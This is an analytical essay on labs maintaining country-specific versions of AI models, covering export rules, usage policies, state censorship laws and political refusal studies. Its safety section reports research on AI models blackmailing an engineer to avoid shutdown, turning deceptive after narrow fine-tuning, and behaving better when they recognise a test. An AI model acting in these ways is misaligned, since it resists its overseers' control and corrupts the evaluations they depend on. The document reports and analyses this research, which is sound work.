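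A lab that checked passports could have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans, so better identity checks would make unequal service easier. They would also spare most American customers from a shutdown, which might make officials more willing to issue such an order. The checks would have to extend to customers' own workers. Greenberg Traurig advised that a company that had built the model into its internal tools would need to know whether any foreign employee or contractor could access it, even indirectly through an automated system.

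Technical support could also become unequal. A lab often relies on engineers in several countries to fix faults and investigate misuse. If an export order barred its foreign staff from a model, a customer in Tokyo might be allowed to use the model but have no engineer on duty during the Tokyo workday who was allowed to investigate a problem.

An export ban only forbids a lab from supplying its model abroad, so it conflicts with another country's law only if that country orders the lab to supply the model. If France requisitioned Larch's model for a national emergency while a letter from the US government barred its export, Larch's Paris office could not obey both governments. If the weights were already on French servers, French officials could avoid relying on US permission, which is one reason governments want models hosted locally.

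The effect of local hosting on the usage policy depends on who runs the model. If Larch runs its own servers in France, it can keep its classifiers, monitoring and account bans in place, although France gains power over the machines. If Larch gives the weights to a French cloud company that runs the model itself, Larch has only a contract requiring that company to use the safeguards. The company could switch them off, or the French state could order it to, and Larch might never find out. How much risk this adds depends on what the model can do without those safeguards.

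China's draft would favor leaving the lab in control, because the ministry promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that operate their own computing centers abroad. A foreign company running a restricted Chinese model on its own machines would face the ordinary licensing process. It could use the model online without a license, but if the lab ran the model on servers in China, the foreign company's user data would go there too, creating the legal problems that DeepSeek has had in Europe.

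## Do labs already apply different rules in different countries?

Labs already apply different rules to different customers, but the rules depend more on whether the customer is a government than on which country it is in. The models' behavior varies more than the written policies do. Chinese models refuse many political requests about China that they would accept about Canada, and American models give somewhat different assessments of the war in Ukraine depending on the language of the question. Chinese law probably explains much of the difference in refusals, but no law requires American models' answers to vary by language.

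### What the written policies say

None of the six labs compared here publishes a separate list of banned uses for each country. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, applies to all users of its services. OpenAI has called these rules universal since October 2025, meaning that one set covers all its products. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers every Google product that refers to it. The French lab Mistral has separate consumer contracts for Europe (*Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area*) and elsewhere (*Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*), but both require customers to follow the same usage policy.

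| Lab | Where the policy applies | Local law | Governments and other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All users of its products | Bans breaking laws "in your jurisdiction" | Tailored contracts for "certain governmental customers"; adjusted safeguards for approved customers |
| OpenAI | All users of its services | Rules are "no substitute for legal requirements" | National security and police uses need approval; "case-by-case exceptions" for partners |
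| Google | Products that refer to the policy | Bans violating "applicable law or regulations" | No government clause; exceptions for "substantial benefits to the public" |
| Meta (Llama 4, 2025) | Anyone who uses the weights, but no license for people or companies based in the EU | Bans breaking the law | Bans military use; Meta exempts the US and allied governments |
| Mistral | Its own platform only | Customers "must comply with applicable laws" | None listed |
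| DeepSeek (2025) | Its app and website | Chinese law governs the contract | The R1 weights carry no usage rules |

Anthropic defers to local law even in its rules for high-stakes advice. If a company uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the patient must know that AI was involved. Local law can add to these requirements, and Anthropic tells users to follow local law where the two conflict, so a contrary statute would lower the minimum standard in that country.

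Some European rules already apply worldwide through labs' usage policies. OpenAI forbids all its customers to infer people's emotions at work or school "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons", or to predict crime from profiling alone. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the same practices in nearly the same words. An employer in Texas therefore can't use ChatGPT to infer its staff's emotions, although American federal law has no such ban. Anthropic's ban on sorting people by biometric data lists almost the same traits as Article 5, including trade union membership.

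Whether a usage policy applies also depends on who runs the model. Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content related to "military and warfare", but it doesn't cover open models or models on a customer's or partner's machines. The French armed forces, which announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, can therefore run Mistral's models on their own computers without breaking the policy. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use the weights for any purpose.

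### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic began making exceptions for governments in 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes "contractual exceptions" for carefully selected agencies. These exceptions change only the written policy. They allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance.

Claude Gov models also differ in their trained behavior. When Anthropic announced them in June 2025, it said they refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Anthropic also lets approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, which varies the safeguards layer by profession instead of by country.

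OpenAI now reviews every proposed national security, intelligence or police use. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* gives priority to the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough. The company also considers a government's respect for human rights, the oversight of its agencies and the risks of the particular use. Police forces in two countries could therefore request the same thing and get different answers under one published standard. Outsiders will find those answers hard to predict, because OpenAI promises to share its growing body of precedents within the company but not with the public.

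OpenAI won't support mass surveillance by any government of people within that government's jurisdiction, whereas the limit Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans. OpenAI's principle would bar a French agency from using the models to monitor everyone in France, but not everyone in Algeria. The red lines in OpenAI's Model Spec rule out mass surveillance without the word "domestic", so the company has published two versions of the same limit.

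Meta has varied its ban on military use of Llama by country. In November 2024 it exempted American agencies and contractors working on national security. It soon extended the exemption to close allies such as Britain, and in September 2025 it added several European and Asian allies, the EU's institutions and NATO. Everyone downloads the same weights, so the exemption changes only who has permission to use them for military purposes.

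### Country versions of assistants

OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This changes what the assistant teaches but doesn't require a different usage policy.

A reported version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates would go much further, because it would change the model's trained behavior. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, wrote that OpenAI was developing it for the Emirati government with G42, an AI group whose chairman is the president's brother. OpenAI would give the finished model extra training to speak the local Arabic dialect, and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

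OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public in the UAE, but to adapt answers where Emirati law prohibits certain content and tell users when it had done so. A filter could do this without changing the model.

Some of OpenAI's promises might not cover the government version. OpenAI says that localization may change ChatGPT's tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". It has also promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Both promises concern products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, and OpenAI doesn't mention extra training in the second. Its red lines apply everywhere, including one against eroding participation in civic life, but a chatbot could flatter a monarch every day without clearly crossing that line.

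xAI made a narrower change in January 2026, after users of its Grok model had created sexualized images of real people without their consent. It blocked Grok from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing in countries where such pictures are illegal. This is a fork in the safeguards.

### Laws on what a model may say

China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed registration.

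A lab can't pass the Chinese tests by blocking every question about politics. Under a technical standard that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, a company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test sample. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the sample from that set.

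The Chinese measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't prevent a Chinese lab from offering users abroad a model without the political restrictions.

In the United States, President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A vendor can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the model's instructions and test results. A vendor that breaks the contract terms may have to pay for removing its model.

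The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, mostly concern how companies build and document the models. A provider must keep technical records, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't require a model to express any particular opinion, though a regulator that considered large-scale manipulation a serious risk might press a lab to change some answers.

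| | China's measures | US order | EU duties on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Services for the public in mainland China | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Companies that supply models in the EU |
| Demands about content | Uphold "core socialist values" | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | No required viewpoint |
| Content restrictions | Subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image and more | Ideological judgments built in without the user's knowledge | No list of banned opinions |
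| How officials check | Security assessment and registration before launch | Contract terms and vendor documents | Records; also testing and incident reports for the most powerful models |

The Chinese and American rules are hard to satisfy with a single model. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a model that passed the Chinese tests would probably refuse to answer or leave out the killings. A federal agency could reasonably call that answer untruthful. A lab could still obey both laws by running two versions, because the Chinese rules apply to services for the mainland Chinese public, and a federal employee in Denver isn't using one.

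The American order could also conflict with Europe's approach to discrimination. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems call for developers of hiring software, for example, to look for biases in their data and correct them. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts to be kept out of models. A lab could probably satisfy both by documenting the correction openly, since the order targets hidden judgments. If an agency still objected, the lab could sell it a different version.

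### Political refusals in Chinese models

In the most informative recent test, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote 72 requests and varied the country by giving each request three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

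| Models | China | A foreign democracy | An invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

In one case, Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers replaced the Canadian city with Chinese ones, Kimi refused and referred the user to official channels.

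The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that would help mobilize others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media similarly removed posts that could bring people together but often left criticism online. The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

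Counting only refusals understates how restricted the models are in Chinese, because it treats evasive answers as help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models gave evasive answers to 23% of the political requests, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Overall refusal rates can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used Wikipedia articles as test material, reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). DeepSeek's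 refusals included subjects such as freedom of speech in China, which an overall rate would hide.

Pan and Xu measured omissions and errors as well as refusals, though on older models. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations per model. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals, and some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

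The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used 190 open questions to measure how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

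CAISI found a larger difference between languages in a Moonshot model. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But its finding that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English is more credible because it didn't support that message. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

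### Legal pressure or training data?

Chinese models could avoid political subjects because the law requires it, or because they learned from text that state censors had already filtered. In the second case, the lab would not have to do anything to make its models avoid those subjects.

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in Chinese and English to test whether Chinese text could fully explain the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If it did, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the foreign ones in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious.

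The timing is also weak evidence of a legal cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the 2023 measures, refused far less than the others. But it also came out of academic research, which might explain its fewer refusals just as well. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that the law caused the refusals.

The Kimi result complicates that argument. The same weights produced far more party talking points in Chinese than in English, which would be expected if Chinese text were a major cause. But Moonshot could also have concentrated its political training on Chinese because the law protects the mainland public. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can answer a question and still repeat the official position.

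Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and those three correctly classified political criticism as something other than mobilization about 95% of the time. Yet they often refused to help with either. This looks more like the result of a deliberate rule or general caution during training than of gaps in the training text.

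The American models in the same test refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about other places. China's measures do not bind these models' developers, so some of the effect can arise without Chinese law. The models may have treated political organizing in China as dangerous for the user.

The most direct evidence of legal pressure is the Chinese regulator's report that companies including 360 improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content during a campaign from April to July 2025. This shows that companies changed their safeguards under official supervision, but not how much of any particular model's behavior comes from those changes. A better test would compare a Chinese lab's domestic service with the same model offered only abroad, where the measures do not apply.

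### Answers that change with the language

American models' answers also vary by language on subjects where no government has required it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war. He asked each question ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores. He then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average for the pro-Russian ones, which gives a difference between -100 and 100.

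The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, with more negative scores showing a stronger lean. The score was -70.5 in Ukrainian, -53.9 in Swedish, -45.0 in Russian and -42.7 in Mandarin. The lean was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at -27.3. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of -0.71 across 41 donors).

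Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in each language entered the training data, but did not trace it there. Weak language skills might explain part of the result, since a model that processes Sango poorly may give a statement in it a score near the middle. That explanation is much less convincing for Russian and Mandarin, which these models handle well.

Models can even take opposite sides of a dispute in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on seven disputes between countries with different languages and found reversals between languages in 36.7% of cases. Some of these positions may have been weak, since in the same study GPT-5 agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then changed its answer after a brief counterargument.

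Language also affects which country's rules a chatbot assumes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers to public-service questions that did not name a country. A user who asks about unemployment insurance may get a confident answer based on the wrong country's law. Changing the system message mostly made the models answer for one country instead of comparing several, but the language of the question still influenced which country it was.

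Telling a model where the user lives can affect answers that have nothing to do with location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with a system message that said only that they were assisting a user in a particular place. The models then mentioned that place in answers to unrelated requests. A lab that applied a national rule by telling its model the user's country could therefore change answers the rule was never meant to affect.

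## What does forking do to safety?

A lab has the most control over a fork that only changes text or settings on a service the lab runs, because it can see the results and undo the change. It has less control over a separately trained model, and almost none once a customer or a state holds the weights. Experiments since 2025 have also shown that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The effect is uneven and often avoidable, and none of these experiments tested a government-ordered fork.

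### Five ways to fork

| What the lab forks | How it can reverse the fork | Who can notice | What control the lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Agree on new terms or end the contract | The two parties, unless they publish the terms | All the technical control it had before |
| System instructions | Edit the text | Users may notice different answers, but rarely see the text | Monitoring, blocking, account bans |
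| Classifier settings | Restore the old settings | Users notice extra blocking; nobody else sees a private exemption | The same, except for whatever it turned off |
| A separately trained model | Move the customer back to the standard model | Anyone with access can test it | The same, if the lab runs the model |
| Weights in someone else's hands | Ask for them back, with no way to check for copies | The holder | Whatever the contract says |

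A fork in contract terms doesn't change the software. If Larch, the invented lab, exempts a police force from its ban on tracking people, testers elsewhere will find no difference in the model, and the model may still refuse to help the police. Larch can end the exemption later, but that won't undo searches the police have already run.

System instructions are easy to reverse, but a small edit can have unintended effects. As the previous section described, telling a model where a user lives can change answers that have nothing to do with location. The model's name can also matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a fictional test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the story called the AI Claude than when it used another name. This result concerns one older model in one test, but a lab that renames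 its assistant for a national version would be wise to retest it even if nothing else changes.

A lab can give one account more freedom than another by using different classifier settings, without changing the model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main new danger is that anyone who steals the login for an exempt account gets the exemption too, at least until the lab notices.

A separately trained model is harder to repair. The lab can stop offering it, but if the customer still needs it, the lab has to train it again and hope that the problem goes away. Anthropic has studied an alternative called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to modules that the developer can switch on or off within one model. The same model might then serve both an approved laboratory and the general public. But this method controls what the model knows,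 so it wouldn't obviously help with a demand to change the model's opinions or remove a refusal.

Once the weights are on someone else's machines, the lab may be unable to intervene. Anthropic's lack of control over Claude Gov was useful in court, where the company was trying to disprove the claim that it might sabotage military systems, as Newsday explains. But it was a weakness for safety, because Anthropic could not have stopped a misuse it disapproved of.

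A single deal can combine several of these forks. Claude Gov had looser contract terms and different training, and it ran on networks that Anthropic could not monitor. The public argument was about the contract, which is the easiest of these to change back, but by then the contract was nearly the only control Anthropic had left.

### Does a narrow change stay narrow?

A lab would normally build a separate version by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks where the answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a fast way to get money and arguing for wiping out humanity.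 The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for producing interesting behavior, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). A copy trained on secure code did not show this misalignment, so the insecure code caused it rather than fine-tuning itself.

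Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same result, with deception increasing the most. They then tried 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and comparing it with a version trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others became misaligned once.

They also found that the side effects came late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before their other behavior got worse. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. A lab that saves its model at regular intervals and tests each copy may therefore be able to avoid the side effects, but an agency that retrains the weights itself and checks only whether the model now does what it wants could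 miss them. Schreiber and Goldstein mention this danger, imagining a defense ministry that trains a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users.

Newer models may resist the effect better. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 versions. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 on average, while the two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. The Qwen result may overstate that model's resistance, because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

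A low average can also hide a large change. Gemma-4-31B's average score barely changed, but its deception score rose by 0.425. Across the eight models, the versions trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions even though they had become more discriminatory. A lab that tested a government version with only those eight questions could easily approve a model that had changed in a way the questions don't measure.

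The obvious repairs are not fully reliable either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code to 20% of the training data by adding ordinary helpful answers. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as code. Even training on 10,000 examples of good behavior after the insecure code did not remove the problem completely.

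The people who test a fork may not use it the way the customer does. A version trained for an army could pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when a request resembles the military examples in its training data.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a skeptical replication, at first found that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately. It then traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in answer length. Fine-tuning did change the models, but small accidents in the data strongly affected how much.

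None of these experiments tested a fork that a state had ordered. They mostly used training data with hidden or plainly harmful behavior, whereas a government would usually want a model to comply openly with requests the government considers legitimate. The nearest comparison is a variation in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues found no wider misalignment in that case. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training. An openly stated purpose therefore seems to reduce the risk without removing it.

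### When good behavior spreads

Labs also rely on the good behavior they teach in narrow training to carry over to other situations, since nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with tests in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

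Training on example answers that also explained why the AI was resisting brought the rate down to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked about as well as the best direct training but used one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

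Training aimed directly at the test also made the problem harder to see, because it lowered the measured rate of misbehavior without improving the results of other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier work, which found that some training methods generalize and others don't. Both results come from Anthropic's own models, and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues mostly used its small and medium-sized ones.

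A lab that creates a fork therefore cannot assume that an exception will apply exactly where intended. Suppose a government wants a model to help its border police identify people in photographs but to keep refusing everyone else. If Larch trains the model on examples alone, it may fail to help in situations the examples left out. If Larch teaches it the reasons for the exception, the model may use them to help a private detective with a similar story. Nobody has published an experiment on this, but one would take fairly few resources.

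### Counting the tests

Each version of the software needs its own tests, because the standard model's results may not hold for it. Suppose Larch has two trained models (standard and government), three sets of system instructions (one for each of its countries) and two classifier settings (normal and relaxed). If customers can have any combination, the number of variants is

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Larch could test the 12 variants with the 3,202 questions that Domingues and colleagues used. If it collected ten answers to each question, as they did for free-form questions, it would need 32,020 answers for each variant and 384,240 for all 12. With four updates a year, the total would be more than 1.5 million answers, compared with about 128,000 for a single worldwide version.

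Larch could reduce the amount of testing by refusing to sell most of the combinations. If it offered only five variants, each round would need 160,100 answers. A customer with different contract terms but the same software would add no model tests. But if Larch handed over the weights and the customer retrained them, the result would be a variant that Larch could not test or even count.

Computers can produce and grade a million answers, so the larger difficulty is testing that needs people. If skilled testers spend two weeks trying to break each variant, every update to 12 variants takes 24 weeks of their time. A lab short of testers will be tempted to test the standard model thoroughly and the others only briefly, although a version with fewer safeguards needs more scrutiny.

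Tests are also getting harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehavior in Anthropic's alignment tests before release, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives auditors less to read. A lab would have to repeat this kind of investigation for each separately trained model.

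AI agents may be able to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not aimed at. A lab might use such agents to repair a dozen variants in parallel. But the agents need a problem that can already be measured, so they would help little with misbehavior that appears only in a customer's secret work.

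### Theft, missing reports and the next demand

Handing over the weights also creates more places to steal them from. If Larch keeps its model in its own data center and gives copies to three governments, a thief can choose the least protected of the four. A stolen government version with its refusals already removed is ready to use, while a standard version would need retraining to remove them. But anyone capable of stealing weights can probably arrange the retraining, so the number of copies and how well they are protected matter more than which version is stolen.

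A fork can also stop news of a fault from spreading. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could fix it for customers everywhere. If a soldier had found the same trick on a classified network, Anthropic might never have heard about it. Secrecy laws can have the same effect between countries. Britain barred Apple from fully discussing its notice with members of the US Congress. A lab under a similar restriction might be unable to warn customers abroad about a weakness that a government had ordered it to build.

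One concession can also make the next demand harder to resist. *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* warns that if Washington can pressure Anthropic into loosening its policy, other companies may face the same choice. Once a lab has built a version without a certain refusal, it can no longer tell the next government that it has no such product, and it has weaker grounds for rejecting a rated order.

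The record so far is mixed on whether one concession leads to another. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon still insisted that it drop the last two. But Britain reportedly narrowed its demand to Apple after the American government objected. Governments evidently ask for less when a demand starts to cause them problems, so further concessions are not inevitable.

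### The case against uniform safeguards

A worldwide rule also has drawbacks, including that somebody has to choose it. All ChatGPT customers are banned from inferring workers' emotions under a rule that closely follows EU law, although voters in Texas had no say in it. A single model isn't neutral either, as the varying answers about the war in Ukraine show. People in different countries disagree about subjects such as sexual content, religion and alcohol, and it is hard to see why a company in San Francisco should settle those disagreements.

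But a lab usually relies on a country's government to tell it what the country wants. The government's word is reasonable evidence in a democracy with a free press, but much weaker evidence in a monarchy that wants a chatbot to follow its political line. The argument also fails for dangers that cross borders. If one country allowed its residents to get help with a nerve agent, people in neighboring countries would share the risk without getting a vote on it.

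**Shared flaws** are a better technical argument for variety. If everyone uses the same safeguards, one successful trick works everywhere. Suppose that each version of a model has a 2% chance of going on sale with a serious flaw that the tests missed. With one worldwide version, there is a 2% chance that every customer has the flaw. With 12 independent versions, the chance that at least one has it is

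1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

but a disaster that affects all customers at once becomes extremely unlikely. If the versions have equal numbers of customers, the expected share of customers with a flawed model is 2% either way.

Forking would then make sense for someone who mainly fears a worldwide failure, but not for someone who fears that a single flawed copy could help a terrorist build a weapon. In practice, it offers less protection than the calculation suggests. Versions made from the same base model share most of their weaknesses, so their flaws are not independent. And if the lab divides the same number of testers among 12 versions, it is more likely to miss a flaw in any given version.

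Many who object to uniform safeguards care less about technical risk than about who decides. In a post quoted by Built In, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service. The accusation raises a serious point. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but neither has much control over a lab's executives, who can rewrite a usage policy whenever they like. The United States has long treated semiconductors and telecommunications equipment as too important to leave entirely to private companies, and *The Government's Block of Anthropic* notes that officials increasingly see AI the same way. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than the risks of imperfect alignment. A lab may think he is wrong, but weighing military risks is part of a defense secretary's job.

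The strength of this argument depends on whether the democratic controls work. Judges and legislators cannot correct a fork they don't know about, and a new use of AI may be lawful only because nobody has voted on it yet. A lab that serves many countries and defers to every lawful government order must also defer to Beijing as well as Washington. If it defers only to governments it considers democratic and well supervised, which is roughly the approach in OpenAI's principles for national security work, its executives are exercising discretion again.

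Finally, a strict lab may lose the customer. By September 2026, OpenAI was doing military work on looser terms, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer had confirmed that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). If the replacement models have weaker safeguards, Anthropic's refusal may have made military AI less safe overall, even though the company kept its own rules intact.

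That conclusion depends on what the rules achieved. Anthropic's two limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honor a contract, so switching suppliers may have weakened enforcement only slightly. The loss of safety would be larger if Anthropic's models were less likely than the new supplier's to misbehave on their own, because the new supplier's contract could not make up for worse training. Nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the two suppliers' models in classified use.

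### Depth and harm

The depth of a fork measures how much control the lab gives up, not how much harm the fork does. A one-line contract change could permit mass surveillance without retraining or extra copies of the weights, and leave testers nothing to find. Training a separate model to speak a local dialect is a much deeper change and would add to the lab's testing work, but it might hurt nobody.

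The technical arguments for uniformity are therefore strongest against changing trained behavior and handing over weights. They have little force against different contract terms or a local filter that the lab runs itself. An objection to a contract that permits surveillance has to be based on arguments against the surveillance itself.

The safety of the shallow forks also depends on the lab controlling the deep layers. While Larch runs the model, it can safely try a relaxed classifier for a hospital in country B, because it can monitor the results and restore the old setting the same day. If the hospital runs the weights on its own machines, Larch can't restore the old setting without the hospital's agreement.

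## What can a lab do when an order contradicts its policy?

When an order contradicts its policy, a lab can obey the order in every country, obey it only in the country that issued it, challenge it in court, or leave that country. It can also design its service in advance so that it has little to hand over or change. Internet companies have tried all five. When an order concerns what users may see, courts often accept compliance in the issuing country alone. Orders to supply a model or disclose a conversation are harder to confine to one country. Orders from the lab's home state are the hardest to deal with, because the lab cannot easily leave.

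### Obeying in every country

A company can turn one country's demand into a rule for all its users, as Yahoo roughly did in 2001. In 2000, two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site, and French law makes displaying Nazi emblems a crime. That May, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. In November it threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs a day, according to a 2006 ruling by an American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme*.

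In early 2001 Yahoo banned items that could promote or glorify hateful and violent groups from auctions on its American site. Yahoo insisted that it had its own reasons for the ban, but whatever they were, Americans could no longer use the site to trade many items that American law allowed them to sell. A judge found that copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins were still on sale there after the ban.

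Applying an order worldwide works when the order only forbids something that no other country requires and few customers would miss. It makes no sense for disclosure orders, because a warrant for one user's chats gives a lab no reason to hand over everyone's.

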